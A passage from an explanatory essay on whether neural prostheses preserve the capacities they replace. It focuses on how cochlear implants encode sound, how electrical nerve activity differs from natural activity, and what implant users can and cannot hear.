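# Whether Neural Prostheses That Replicate Neural Signalling Preserve the Capacities They Serve

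## What it means to replace a neural signal and preserve a capacity

A neural prosthesis is a device that takes over or bypasses part of the nervous system by exchanging signals with living neurons. The most common is the cochlear implant, which gives deaf people a form of hearing by stimulating the nerve that runs from the ear to the brain. In the preprint *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, Banerjee, Saddler and colleagues (2025) put the number in use at over one million. They report fewer than 2,000 auditory brainstem implants, which stimulate the hearing pathway one step further in, and fewer than 1,000 retinal implants for blind people. Engineers have also built devices that link the brain to the spinal cord across an injury, and experimental devices that stand in for part of a memory circuit.

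A cochlear implant produces activity in the nerve that differs drastically from a healthy ear's, but some users can hold a conversation over the telephone, where they can't lip-read. So an artificial part can get the signal wrong in many respects and still restore much of a capacity. A capacity here is something a person or animal can do or experience, such as understanding speech, seeing shapes or remembering a picture. Engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers all have reasons to ask how much of the signal a device has to get right, and for which capacities.

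### Neurons, spikes and the route from ear to cortex

A neuron is a cell that adds up incoming signals and passes a signal on if the total is large enough. The incoming signals change the voltage across the cell's membrane, and these changes add together. When they push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the neuron fires a spike, also called an action potential. Byrne's textbook chapter *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials* lists three basic features of spikes: a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, it happens in full or not at all, and a stronger stimulus produces more spikes rather than larger ones.

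In hearing, the chain starts with the hair cells, several thousand of which sit in rows along a membrane in the cochlea, the snail-shaped organ of the inner ear. Sound moves the membrane, the hairs bend, ions enter the cell and its voltage changes. The cell then releases a chemical messenger, glutamate, onto the endings of the auditory nerve. A junction where one cell influences the next is called a synapse. At a synapse between two neurons, a spike lets calcium into the end of the sending fibre, and the calcium triggers the release. According to the textbook chapter *Neurotransmitter Release*, this keeps the release close in time to the spike.

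Gray traces the rest of the route in *Auditory System*. The nerve fibres end in the cochlear nuclei in the brainstem. From there, many fibres cross to the other side and reach the superior olive, where single cells first receive input from both ears. The signal then passes through the inferior colliculus in the midbrain and the medial geniculate body in the thalamus to the auditory cortex, on the upper part of the temporal lobe. High and low frequencies excite opposite ends of the cochlea, and this separation persists up to the cortex.

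The neural code is how the number, timing and location of spikes carry information. In the auditory nerve, location (which fibres fire) reflects the sound's frequency, and the number of spikes reflects its intensity. Spikes also tend to fall at a particular point in each cycle of the sound wave, with sub-millisecond precision, which hearing scientists call phase locking. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, describe the brain's use of this fine timing as among the most debated issues in their field. Most researchers accept that it helps people locate sounds, because a sound from one side reaches the two ears microseconds apart, but they disagree about its role in other kinds of hearing. Nobody has found a circuit that extracts fine timing from one ear alone, and precision drops at every synapse along the auditory pathway. An engineer imitating the nerve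 therefore has to choose what to copy without knowing for certain which features of the signal the brain uses.

An implant's success also depends partly on changes in the brain that receives its signals. Plasticity is lasting change in neural connections or responses through experience, injury or training, and much of it takes place at synapses. *Neural Substrate Expansion for the Restoration of Brain Function* (Chen, Jgamadze and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which functions spread into areas of cortex that had lost their usual role after an amputation. Implant users' speech scores typically rise over months or years after surgery. Banerjee and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to recognise words from simulated normal nerve activity. When they gave it simulated implant input instead, it recognised almost nothing until they retrained it. Some real users do better than that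 on the first day, so the model probably overstates the problem.

### Receptor replacement, bypass and stage replacement

To work out what survives replacement, it helps more to sort neural prostheses by whether the lost tissue sensed, carried signals or computed than by the direction in which signals travel. Engineers often sort them by direction, which is sensible for engineering purposes. Hsiao, Song and Berger (2013), in *Nonlinear dynamical model based control of in vitro hippocampal output*, distinguish devices that read the brain to move something outside it, such as a robotic arm; devices that turn sights or sounds into stimulation; and devices that carry signals from one neural region to another.

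A receptor replacement does the work of lost sense receptors and drives the surviving neurons behind them. The cochlear implant is the standard case. The hair cells no longer work, the auditory nerve is at least partly intact, and electrodes stimulate the nerve directly. Everything from the nerve inwards is still biological, and Chen and colleagues note that devices of this sort typically need an intact brain to work well. This limits what their success can prove. If a deaf person follows speech through an implant, the brain's own processing can evidently cope with a strange and impoverished input. Whether an artificial part could do any of that processing is a separate matter. (The line is a little blurred, since the cochlea sorts sound by frequency before any neuron fires, and the implant does this sorting electronically. But the sorting was never the work of neurons.)

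A bypass carries signals across a broken connection between two working parts. *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface* (Lorach, Galvez and colleagues, 2023) describes one given to a 38-year-old man who had injured his spinal cord at the neck in a cycling accident ten years earlier. Such injuries mostly spare the neurons in the lower cord that produce walking, but cut them off from the brain's commands. Two implants, each with 64 electrodes, record activity over the part of the man's cortex that controls movement. A portable computer estimates which movement he intends, and 16 electrodes over the lower cord stimulate the places where sensory nerve roots enter it. The computer interprets the signal rather than just relaying it, but his cortex still plans the movement and his spinal cord still provides the final drive to the muscles. A bypass therefore tests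 whether the tissue at the far end can do its job with a decoded and re-encoded signal.

A stage replacement takes a processing region's inputs and supplies the outputs that region would have produced. The hippocampus, a structure that the brain needs in order to form long-term memories, is a convenient place to try this, because signals pass through three of its subregions in order: the dentate gyrus, then CA3, then CA1. Suppose that disease has destroyed CA3. The design that Hsiao and colleagues propose has three steps:

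1. Record the activity in the dentate gyrus.
2. Use a mathematical model to predict how CA1 would have responded if CA3 were still working.
3. Calculate the strength of electrical pulse that will make CA1 respond in that way, and deliver it.

The calculation in the last step is necessary because CA1 does not respond in proportion to the current, and its response to one pulse depends on the pulses before it. The team tested the design on slices of rat hippocampus 400 micrometres thick. The calculated pulses evoked responses in CA1 that closely matched those recorded when signals took the natural route through CA3. The match was in the size of the summed response of many cells, not in the spikes of single neurons. Because memory cannot be tested in a slice of tissue, the result is evidence only about the signal.

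Only a stage replacement puts an artificial part where neural computation used to be, so only its success bears directly on whether something else can do a neuron's job. Stage replacements also have the least evidence behind them. In 2016 Chen and colleagues could cite prototypes for the hippocampus, the prefrontal cortex and the cerebellum, while the cochlear implant had a very large clinical record.

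### Four questions to ask of any device

"Does it work?" is too blunt a question to ask of a prosthesis. It runs together at least four others:

1. Does the task come back?
2. How close to normal is performance, and under what conditions does it fail?
3. Does the device reproduce the natural signal?
4. Does the experience match the natural one?

With the device on, the man with the brain–spine interface could walk with crutches, climb stairs and cross uneven ground. When the researchers switched it off in an early session, he immediately lost the ability to step, and he regained it when they switched it on again.

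His performance fell short of normal. He used crutches, and when he tried to control six leg joints separately, with rest as a seventh option, the system identified his intention 74% of the time (guessing would give 14%) and took about a second to do so.

The device stimulates sensory roots and updates the strength of stimulation every 300 milliseconds. It does not recreate the commands that used to run down the spinal cord. Its effects resemble normal function more than its signal does. His movements and muscle activity were markedly closer to those of healthy walkers than when sensors on his feet controlled the same stimulation.

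He described his control over his legs as natural, whereas with the foot sensors the stimulation often did not match his intentions. This is encouraging, but it is one man's report, and it concerns only control, not other aspects of how walking feels.

After training with the device, the patient could walk with crutches even when it was off. By then his own nervous system was providing part of the recovered capacity, but anyone who tested him only with the device on would have attributed all of it to the electronics.

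The question about experience is the hardest to answer for any device. The main evidence is what people report, which rats and monkeys cannot give, and someone deaf from birth has no natural hearing to compare with an implant. The other questions are easier, but a device that does well on one may not do well on the next. Cochlear implants, for example, restore much of the ability to perform a task even though their signal is unnatural, and the hippocampal slice experiments reproduced a signal faithfully without involving a task.

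### Functional equivalence and grain

Two parts are functionally equivalent if they do the same thing. Whether they do the same thing always depends on the grain, meaning the level of detail at which someone describes the function.

Suppose two parts, A and B, receive the same input x, and let g be a description of a part's output that includes some facts and omits the rest. A and B are equivalent at grain g if g(A(x)) = g(B(x)), within some stated tolerance, for every input x that matters.

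Suppose A is a natural auditory nerve, B is an artificial one, and the input is the spoken word "boat". One fibre in A fires at 2, 6, 8 and 14 milliseconds, each time on a peak of a 500 Hz component of the sound, whose cycle lasts 2 milliseconds. The matching fibre in B also fires four times, but at 1.3, 4.9, 8.6 and 13.1 milliseconds. Suppose the other fibres differ in the same way, and that the same listener, connected first to A and then to B, reports hearing "boat" both times. For this input, A and B are equivalent at the grain of the word heard and at the grain of spike counts. They are not equivalent at the grain of spike times with a tolerance of half a millisecond, because every spike in B's fibre differs from its counterpart in A's by more than that. Matching spike times would guarantee matching counts, but not the reverse.

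Saddler and McDermott ran a similar comparison in simulation. They trained artificial neural networks on the output of a simulated ear with 32,000 nerve fibres, and varied how precisely the spikes followed the sound wave. Phase locking held up to about 3,000 Hz in the most faithful version, but only to about 50 Hz in the most degraded one. The average firing rates across the fibres stayed almost the same, so the two versions differed mainly in spike timing. With the degraded nerve, accuracy fell by only 2.1% for recognising words in noise but by 10.5% for recognising voices, and the average error in locating a sound grew by 6.4 degrees.

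These two nerves are nearly equivalent for recognizing words, but clearly not for identifying or locating a speaker. The added detail from extending phase locking past 1,000 Hz, however, did not improve sound localization in realistic scenes.

The researchers tested models rather than human listeners because nobody can adjust phase locking in a living human nerve. They also trained a separate set of networks for each version of the nerve, so the figures show what is possible once everything downstream of the nerve has adapted to it. A listener whose nerve suddenly changed from one version to the other would probably do worse.

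In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that a perfect functional duplicate of a brain is not a coherent idea, because two systems can always differ in some further detail, such as a millisecond of timing or a few ions. Systems can only be functionally similar to some degree, which is why the definition includes a tolerance. He also observes that neurons do not respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice, so at a fine enough grain even a healthy neuron is not equivalent to itself.

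Philosophers care whether replacing a neural signal preserves a capacity because of the gradual replacement argument, which holds that consciousness would survive if neurons were swapped one by one for artificial parts with the same function. Many take it to support substrate independence, the claim that mental properties depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on how much detail of the neurons' functions the artificial parts must replicate.

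## How a cochlear implant turns sound into nerve activity

A cochlear implant measures how much energy a sound has in each of one or two dozen frequency bands and passes those measurements to the auditory nerve as electrical pulses. It discards nearly everything else in the sound wave, and gives the nerve much less information than a healthy ear does.

### What a healthy cochlea sends to the brain

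Unrolled, the human cochlea would be about 35 millimetres long. The basilar membrane, the flexible strip that carries the hair cells, runs along it. The strip is narrow and stiff at the end nearest the middle ear (the base) and wide and floppy at the far end (the apex), so high frequencies shake it most near the base and low frequencies near the apex. A formula that Greenwood published in 1990 gives the frequency f, in hertz, that shakes it most at any given place:

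f = 165.4 × (10^(2.1x) − 0.88)

Here x is the distance from the apex as a fraction of the whole length. The formula gives about 20 Hz at the apex, 1,700 Hz halfway along and 20,700 Hz at the base, which is roughly the range of human hearing.

The ear also responds to a very wide range of sound levels, and no single fibre covers all of it. Scientists measure level in decibels (dB), where every 20 dB is a tenfold increase in sound pressure and 0 dB is about the quietest sound a person can hear. In the simulated healthy ear that Banerjee and colleagues built, 60% of the fibres start to respond at 0 dB and reach their maximum firing rate at 20 dB. Another 25% respond between 12 and 52 dB. The remaining 15% start at 28 dB and reach their maximum at 108 dB. Together, the fibres cover a 250,000-fold range of sound pressure.

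A phase-locked fibre needn't fire on every cycle of the sound. With a 1,000 Hz tone it can't, because its maximum in this simulation is 250 spikes a second. It fires near the peak of one cycle, misses a few, and fires near the peak of another. Which cycles it misses is partly random, because the hair cell releases its chemical messenger at partly random moments. Neighbouring fibres miss different cycles, so a group of them can mark every cycle.

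Signals also travel from the brain to the ear. Some fibres from the brainstem end on the outer hair cells, which amplify the movement of the basilar membrane. Activity in these fibres reduces the amplification, so the brain can adjust the ear's sensitivity, for instance in steady background noise.

### From microphone to electrode

An implant user wears a microphone and a processor on the outside of the head. The processor sends instructions by radio to a receiver under the skin, which supplies current to a row of electrodes in one of the cochlea's fluid-filled channels. *Perfecting Sensory Restoration and the Unmet Need for Personalized Medicine* names three manufacturers with approval in the United States: Cochlear, MED-EL and Advanced Bionics. Their devices differ in detail but, according to *Listening to Music Through Hearing Aids*, follow the same general sequence of steps.

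The processor first digitises the sound and evens out large changes in volume. Band-pass filters then split the sound into frequency bands. Low bands go to the electrodes nearest the apex of the cochlea and high bands to those nearest the base, imitating the cochlea's natural frequency map. *Place and Temporal Cues in Cochlear Implant Pitch and Melody Perception* describes Cochlear processors whose eight lowest filters have centres 122 Hz apart, from 245 to 1,101 Hz, and whose higher bands are wider.

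Within a band, the signal is a rapid oscillation whose strength rises and falls more slowly. The processor keeps the slow variation in strength, called the envelope, and discards the rapid oscillation, or fine structure. A common way to extract the envelope is to remove the negative half of the wave and smooth what is left.

The next step is compression. An audiologist finds two current levels for each electrode, usually by asking the user: the threshold level T, which is just audible, and the comfort level C, above which the sound would be uncomfortably loud. *The Effect of Automatic Gain Control Structure and Release Time* puts the gap between them at only 10 to 20 dB, whereas the speech of a single talker covers 40 to 50 dB, and the overall level varies by another 30 dB or so between casual conversation and shouting. The processor therefore has to squeeze a wide range of sound levels into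 a narrow range of currents. A simple rule for doing this is:

I = T + (C − T) × (S − S₀) / R

I is the current, S is the sound level in the band, S₀ is the quietest level the device passes on, and R is the range of levels it covers, with the last three in decibels. Any sound louder than S₀ + R gets the current C. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Electrical Dynamic Range and Speech Perception Outcomes* (Salvago, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula of this form obtained from Advanced Bionics, whose devices start at 25 dB and by default cover 60 dB. Other devices use a curve instead of a straight line. Cochlear's, for example, rises steeply for quiet sounds and flattens out for loud ones.

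The 36 Advanced Bionics users in that study had an average T level of 19 units and an average C level of 223 units, a gap of about 21 dB. The size of the gap did not predict how well they recognised speech.

The last step is to deliver the current. If two electrodes are active at once, their electric fields add together in the fluid and distort each other's effects. In 1991, Wilson and colleagues published a solution in *Nature* called continuous interleaved sampling (CIS). Each electrode delivers brief pulses at a fixed rate, the height of the pulses follows the compressed envelope, and the electrodes take turns so that no two pulses overlap. The standard processor at the time sent continuous waveforms to all the electrodes at once. Seven experienced users tried both, and all recognised speech better with CIS. The strategies in wide use today are all variations on CIS.

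Suppose an implant has 12 electrodes and each one delivers 900 pulses a second. Together they deliver 10,800 pulses a second, so each pulse has a slot of about 93 microseconds. Most implants use pulses with a positive and a negative phase, because a pulse with only one phase would leave electric charge in the tissue. *Computational Modeling of Synchrony in the Auditory Nerve* simulates pulses with two 25-microsecond phases separated by an 8-microsecond gap. Each pulse lasts 58 microseconds, which leaves about 35 microseconds of its slot unused.

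### One vowel through the chain

Suppose a man says "ee", as in "see", to someone with this 12-electrode implant. His vocal folds open and close 120 times a second, so the sound is made up of 120 Hz and its multiples (240, 360, 480 and so on). His mouth and throat strengthen the multiples near certain frequencies, known as formants. For this vowel, the first three formants are at roughly 270, 2,290 and 3,010 Hz, and listeners identify the vowel mainly from the first two.

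*Electrically evoked mismatch negativity from speech stimuli* gives 70 to 8,500 Hz as the range of the MED-EL processors in its clinic. If the filters divide that range into 12 equal steps on a logarithmic scale, the first formant falls in band 4, the second in band 9 and the third in band 10. Let T be 50 microamps and C be 500 microamps on every electrode, with S₀ at 25 dB and R at 60 dB. For some invented but plausible sound levels, the formula gives these currents:

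| Band | Frequencies | Sound level | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (first formant) | 232–347 Hz | 65 dB | 350 microamps |
| 7 (between formants) | 771–1,150 Hz | 31 dB | 95 microamps |
| 9 (second formant) | 1,716–2,560 Hz | 55 dB | 275 microamps |
| 10 (third formant) | 2,560–3,819 Hz | 49 dB | 230 microamps |

The formants still appear as peaks in the current, but these are much flatter than in the sound. The sound pressure in band 4 is 50 times that in band 7, while the current in band 4 is less than four times that in band 7.

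Band 9 contains seven multiples of 120 Hz, from 1,800 to 2,520 Hz. These drift in and out of step 120 times a second, so the envelope rises and falls at the rate of the speaker's voice. At 900 pulses a second, the electrode samples each rise and fall seven or eight times, so some trace of the voice's pitch reaches the nerve unless heavy smoothing removes it. Banerjee and colleagues smoothed away fluctuations faster than about 50 Hz in their simulated processor and found that raising the limit to 160 Hz didn't substantially improve performance.

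Band 4 contains only one multiple, at 240 Hz. A single steady frequency has a flat envelope, so electrode 4 delivers 900 identical pulses a second. In a healthy ear, the fibres at that place would fire in step with the 240 Hz wave, whose peaks come about 4.2 milliseconds apart. The pulses contain no trace of those peaks. A steady 300 Hz tone at the same level would produce exactly the same pulses on the same electrode. (Real filters overlap a little, so the neighbouring electrodes would give some hint of the difference.)

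### Picking peaks and restoring fine timing

More electrodes leave less time for each pulse. Cochlear's devices have up to 22, and if all of them delivered 900 pulses a second, each slot would last 51 microseconds, too short for the 58-microsecond pulse. Peak-picking strategies, such as Cochlear's standard Advanced Combination Encoder (ACE), use fewer electrodes at a time. In each short frame of sound, the processor compares the envelopes and stimulates only the electrodes for the bands with the most energy. The processors in *Clinical implications of intraoperative eABRs to the Evo®-CI electrode array recipients* used another peak-picking strategy and chose eight bands per frame. At 900 pulses a second, eight electrodes would have slots of 139 microseconds. For "ee", the processor would keep the formants and drop the quiet bands between them, which is probably a small loss.

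Advanced Bionics designed HiRes 120 to convey finer frequency detail. It divides the current between two neighbouring electrodes so that the electric field peaks somewhere between them.

Neither strategy restores the fine structure. MED-EL's Fine Structure Processing tries to, by timing the pulses on the electrodes nearest the apex to the sound wave in those electrodes' bands. With "ee", electrode 4 would then time its pulses to the cycles of the 240 Hz wave instead of delivering them at a constant 900 a second. *Computational Modeling of Synchrony in the Auditory Nerve* includes a more literal version, which delivers one pulse at every peak of the filtered wave.

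It is unclear how much of this timing the brain can use. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks they had trained to locate sounds. Fine Structure Processing preserved the differences in arrival time between the two ears, but the networks hardly used them. The researchers suggest that the timing gets corrupted between the electrode and the nerve, or is too unreliable in rooms with noise and echoes.

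*Neurophysiological sensitivity to envelope and pulse timing interaural time differences* recounts a more hopeful result. In an experiment by Schnupp and colleagues, rats with an implant in each ear learned to judge which side a stimulus came from. They relied on the timing of individual pulses rather than the envelope, both at 900 pulses a second, a common rate in clinics, and at 4,500. So a living auditory pathway can use pulse timing when a device controls that timing precisely in both ears. This is compatible with the networks' result, because the rats heard clean pulse trains and the networks had to process realistic scenes.

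### How electrical activity differs from natural activity

The table below compares the two kinds of input. The nerve fibre figures are those Banerjee and colleagues used in their simulations, and the usual number of electrodes comes from *Distinct cortical encoding of acoustic and electrical cochlear stimulation* (Hight, Insanally and colleagues, 2025).

| | Healthy ear | Cochlear implant |
|---|---|---|
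| Separate sources of input | several thousand hair cells | 12 to 22 electrodes |
| Range of levels that one fibre covers | 20 to 80 dB | about 6 dB |
| Range that the whole nerve covers | about 108 dB | about 15 dB |
| Firing in silence | up to 70 spikes a second | almost none |
| Timing of spikes | follows the sound wave, up to about 3,000 Hz | follows the pulses |
| Signals from the brain to the ear | adjust sensitivity | have no effect on the implant |

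The number of electrodes overstates the number of separate messages that an implant can send, because of current spread, the flow of stimulating current to neurons other than those an electrode is meant to drive. The fluid in the cochlea is salty and conducts electricity well. A simple model of the spread is:

V = V₀ × exp(−d/λ)

V₀ is the strength of the field at the electrode, d is the distance along the cochlea, and λ is a constant that is larger when the current spreads further. The simulated implant has 16 electrodes about 1 millimetre apart. If λ is 3 millimetres, the field at the next electrode is still 70% of V₀. The nerve goes from no response to its maximum response within 15 dB, so a current just strong enough to drive the nearest fibres to their maximum would also begin to excite fibres 5 millimetres away in both directions, a stretch that holds about ten electrodes. For the vowel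 "ee", the groups of fibres that respond to the second and third formants would overlap heavily.

Friesen and colleagues found in 2001 that users' speech recognition improved with more electrodes, but only up to seven or eight. Current spread is the usual explanation for this limit.

In most devices, current flows from one electrode in the cochlea to a distant one outside it. Engineers can narrow the current's spread by returning it through neighbouring electrodes instead, but the implant then needs more power and higher voltages. In Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, a network with implant input needed speech to be 7.9 dB louder, relative to the noise, than a network with healthy input did to recognise half the words. Returning the current through the electrodes on both sides cut this deficit by 4 dB, about half, but made little difference to locating sounds. Human tests of narrower fields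 have given less clear results, but most were single sessions, which gave listeners no time to get used to the new signal.

Electrical stimulation also makes nerve fibres fire more synchronously than sound does. In a healthy nerve, hair cells release neurotransmitter partly at random, so the spikes of neighbouring fibres are scattered over several cycles of the sound. An implant's pulse acts directly on the fibres, so those within reach of a strong pulse fire at almost the same instant. The missing hair cells also explain the narrow range of levels in the table. Without them, sensitive and insensitive fibres no longer differ, and all of them go from not firing to their maximum firing rate within a few decibels.

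An electrode array usually doesn't reach the apex of the cochlea, so the implant sends the lowest frequencies to fibres that would normally respond to higher ones. In the simulated implant, the electrode nearest the apex is about 8 millimetres from it and receives a band centred at 150 Hz. The natural frequency at that place is about 360 Hz by Greenwood's formula, more than an octave higher. Users' sense of pitch can partly adapt to this mismatch.

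With a cochlear implant, the brain has no control over the ear. Fibres from the brainstem normally act on the outer hair cells, which the implant bypasses. The processor adjusts its own volume, but only in response to the sound, without input from the listener's brainstem.

The auditory nerve is only the first stage, and later stages might in principle remove these differences. Hight and colleagues tested this in rats by placing a grid of 60 electrodes on the surface of the auditory cortex and recording its responses to tones, then to a cochlear implant after deafening the animals. One statistical decoder could identify which tone a rat had heard, and another could identify which implant electrode had been active. But a decoder trained on the responses to tones failed on the responses to the implant, even in the same animals. The researchers suggest that the pitch an implant produces is fundamentally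 different from natural pitch. That goes beyond the evidence, since recordings from the surface of the brain cannot show what a rat hears. The recordings were also made soon after the animals lost their hearing, before the cortex had much time to adapt. Still, the results make it unlikely that the early stages of the pathway simply convert the implant's signal back into a normal one.

### Using light to reduce current spread

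Light is easier to confine to a small area than electric current, so researchers are developing optical cochlear implants, which have a row of tiny light sources in place of the electrodes. Auditory neurons don't normally respond to light, so researchers first use a virus to insert a gene for a channelrhodopsin, a protein that forms a channel in the cell's membrane. When light strikes the channel, it opens and the neuron fires. The developers of this technique, called optogenetics, won a Nobel Prize in October 2026, as Nyarsik reported in *Licht-Gene, die Blinde wieder sehen lassen* (2026).

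The channel needs to keep working through long periods of stimulation, and to do so with little light because the implant runs on a battery. In *Efficient and sustained optogenetic control of sensory and cardiac systems*, Alekseev, Hunniford and colleagues (2025) changed two amino acids in a protein called ChRmine, whose current under steady light falls to about a fifth of its initial peak. The current of the new version, ChReef, settles at about three-fifths of its peak. With ChReef in the neurons, flashes of a few billionths of a joule could stimulate the hearing pathway in rodents and non-human primates.

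Stimulating the nerve with light may improve timing less than it improves place. The light-sensitive channel ChReef takes about 30 milliseconds to close after a flash, while one cycle of a 120 Hz voice lasts just over 8 milliseconds. A neuron can fire again before all its channels have closed, but slow channels make it harder for the neuron to follow rapid flashes. *Channelrhodopsin variants for high-rate optogenetic neurostimulation at low light intensities* presents channels intended for faster stimulation. However, an optical implant that sends only envelopes would leave out the fine structure, no matter how precisely it aimed the light.

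The most direct comparison so far comes from a 2026 study in gerbils at the University Medical Center Göttingen, described in idw's press release *For better hearing restoration* (2026). According to philenews' *Κώφωση*, the researchers recorded signals in the animals' brains while stimulating the cochlea with light or current. The signals from different light sources were more distinct than those from electrical stimulation, even when the light sources were close together. This is good evidence that light reduces the overlap between channels. The researchers do not yet know whether light can convey anything as complex as speech.

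HNA's *Neues Implantat aus Göttingen* reported that Tobias Moser of the Göttingen group had planned to begin a trial in patients in 2026, but accounts of the gerbil study still describe the technology as experimental. Patients would need gene therapy as well as an implant, so the safety questions are larger than for a new electrode. In *Optical induction of auditory perception via cochlear stimulation in Mongolian gerbils*, Tamai, Uenaka and colleagues (2026) avoided gene therapy by shining an infrared laser at the cochlea through the eardrum. The gerbils learned to treat the laser as a signal that water was coming.

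Electrodes could also get closer to the nerve. In *Stimulation-Stability and Preclinical Bench Testing of a New Auditory Nerve Interface*, Stump, Strahl and colleagues (2026) describe an implant whose fine electrodes penetrate the auditory nerve, so the current doesn't have to cross the cochlea's bony wall. Surgeons in Hannover placed an auditory nerve implant in a deaf woman in August 2026, as part of a clinical trial that Fischer describes in *Hören dank Cochlea-Implantat*.

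## What cochlear implant users can and cannot hear

Most people who go deaf as adults and then get a cochlear implant can follow one person talking in a quiet room. Far fewer can do it in a noisy restaurant, and very few can recognise a tune from its pitches alone. Results also vary widely, even between people with the same model of implant.

### Speech in quiet, in noise and on the telephone

Audiologists usually test speech recognition by playing unrelated one-syllable words and counting how many the listener repeats correctly. *Threshold-distance functions predict speech recognition with cochlear implants* (Kludt, Ewald and colleagues, 2025) reports that implant users average around 60% in most groups, with the best above 90%. The study's own patients were 14 German adults with 15 implants of the same model, and all had lost their hearing after learning to speak. About a year after surgery,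 their scores ranged from 0 to 90%, and 11 of the 15 implants gave scores of at least 50%.

The 36 Italian users in the study by Salvago and colleagues did a little better, averaging about 70%, and nine got every word right. But their test was probably easier, with two-syllable words in lists of only ten, and the researchers used each person's best score across several loudness levels.

A score of 60% sounds worse than it is. In 1988, Boothroyd and Nittrouer found that the share of words a listener recognises (w) depends on the share of individual speech sounds (p) in a simple way:

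w = p^j

Here j is the number of independent pieces of information in a word. For English words with three sounds, it is about 2.5 rather than 3, because real words are partly predictable. A listener who gets 60% of such words right therefore hears a little over 80% of the speech sounds correctly. In conversation, listeners can use grammar and subject matter to work out much of what they miss.

Noise uses up this margin. Clinics measure its effect by finding how loud speech must be, relative to the noise, for a listener to understand half of it. In the Oldenburg sentence test, people with normal hearing manage this when the speech is about 7 dB quieter than the noise. The best result among the 15 implants in Kludt and colleagues' sample was 2.9 dB quieter. Only four implants gave any result with the speech quieter than the noise, and three were recorded at 12 dB louder, the test's upper limit,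 which is also assigned to patients who understand too little to take it. Near the halfway point, one decibel changes a normal listener's score by about 17 percentage points, so a few decibels make a large difference.

Implant users who understand speech well in quiet do not always understand it well in noise. The woman with the best result in noise had recognised only 55% of words in quiet. A man who had recognised 90% in quiet needed the sentences to be 1.7 dB louder than the noise.

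Telephone calls are hard for implant users partly because a traditional line carries only about 300 to 3,400 Hz. In a 2006 survey by Anderson and colleagues, about 70% of MED-EL implant users said they used the telephone at least to some degree. The figure is probably higher now that processors can receive calls by Bluetooth, without a handset held against a microphone.

*The rise of cochlear gene therapy* reports that nearly one in five cochlear implant outcomes are unsatisfactory. According to the same review, even the best users need more mental effort than other people to understand speech.

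### Melody, tone of voice and location

Implants do worst at conveying pitch. Gfeller and colleagues (2002) measured the smallest difference in pitch that listeners could hear between two notes. Listeners with normal hearing needed about one semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys. Implant users needed seven and a half on average, though individuals ranged from one to 24 semitones (two octaves). The first leap in "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" is seven semitones, so the average user in that study would have struggled to hear the change in pitch.

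The spacing of the filters partly explains this. In Cochlear's processors, the two lowest filters are centred at 245 and 367 Hz, which are also seven semitones apart. A note between them excites both electrodes, and their balance gives some finer information, but current spread blurs it.

Implant users perceive rhythm much better than pitch. When Kong and colleagues (2004) played familiar tunes with the rhythm intact, implant users could recognise some of them. When all the notes were equally long, implant users did no better than guessing, while people with normal hearing still recognised nearly every tune.

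In many languages this loss affects words as well as music. The Mandarin syllable "ma" can mean "mother", "hemp", "horse" or "scold", depending on whether the pitch stays high, rises, dips or falls. Peng and colleagues (2004) tested 30 children with implants who had been deaf since before they learned to speak. When choosing between two tones, the children were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may have relied partly on cues other than pitch, since Mandarin tones also differ in length and in how loudness changes over the syllable.

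Listeners use similar cues to recognise emotion in a voice. Luo, Fu and Galvin (2007) played listeners sentences that actors had spoken in an angry, anxious, happy, sad or neutral tone. Normal-hearing listeners identified the tone of nearly all the sentences, while implant users did so for fewer than half. Implant users scored even lower when all the sentences were equally loud, which suggests that they had relied partly on angry speech being louder than sad speech.

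Locating a sound depends on comparing what the two ears hear, so a single implant gives very little information about where a sound is. Users with two implants get usable differences in loudness between the ears but hardly any in timing. *Treating Hearing Loss* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives 6 degrees as the typical error for people with normal hearing. Banerjee and colleagues compared published results from people with two implants to results from their own neural networks. The network with implant input made errors about three times as large as those of the network with normal input. The best implant users performed about as well as the network with implant input, and many did much worse. Both the users and that network also tended to confuse different positions far to one side.

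### Why a few bands are enough for speech

In 1995, Shannon, Zeng and colleagues published an experiment in *Science* that showed how little frequency detail listeners need to understand speech. They divided recorded speech into between one and four frequency bands, extracted the envelope of each, and used it to control the loudness of a band of noise covering the same frequencies. The result sounds like a harsh whisper, with no fine structure and almost no frequency detail. Researchers now call this technique noise vocoding and often use it to simulate an implant for people with normal hearing.

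Eight listeners with normal hearing practised and then tried to identify consonants, vowels and sentences. With one frequency band they could often tell the type of consonant, for example a "t" rather than an "s", but could not understand much speech. With three bands they recognised speech well, and with four they understood simple sentences almost perfectly. Removing fluctuations faster than 50 Hz made little difference.

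The earlier example of a man saying "ee" to someone with a 12-electrode implant helps show why this works for speech but not for melody. The first formant excites electrode 4 and the second excites electrode 9. If he says "oo" instead, as in "boot", the first formant stays on electrode 4, but the second falls from 2,290 Hz to about 870 Hz and moves to electrode 7. Even with a lot of current spread, a shift of two electrodes changes which fibres fire most.

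If he sings the "ee" one semitone higher, his voice goes from 120 to 127 Hz and the multiple in band 4 goes from 240 to 254 Hz. Both frequencies fall inside band 4, so the pulses on electrode 4 don't change. The new pitch shows up only in the currents on the higher electrodes, which fluctuate 127 times a second instead of 120, unless the processor has smoothed those fluctuations away.

Many distinctions between words, like the one between "ee" and "oo", involve large differences in frequency or changes slow enough for the envelope to carry. Most words contain several such clues, so a listener who misses one can often rely on the others. A melody without its rhythm lacks these additional clues.

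However, Shannon and colleagues' listeners had healthy ears, so their hair cells turned the vocoded sound into fairly ordinary nerve activity, with the usual range of firing rates and a natural scatter of spikes. The experiment therefore shows that coarse envelopes contain enough information to understand speech, but not that a deaf person's brain can extract it from electrical pulses.

### How many channels users benefit from

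Implant users in Friesen and colleagues' 2001 experiment stopped benefiting from additional electrodes at seven or eight, although an implant with 22 should have plenty to spare if four bands are enough. The researchers programmed the processors of 19 users to deliver sound to only some of the electrodes, then tested the users on vowels, consonants, words and sentences in quiet and at four levels of noise. Five people with normal hearing took the same tests with noise-vocoded speech.

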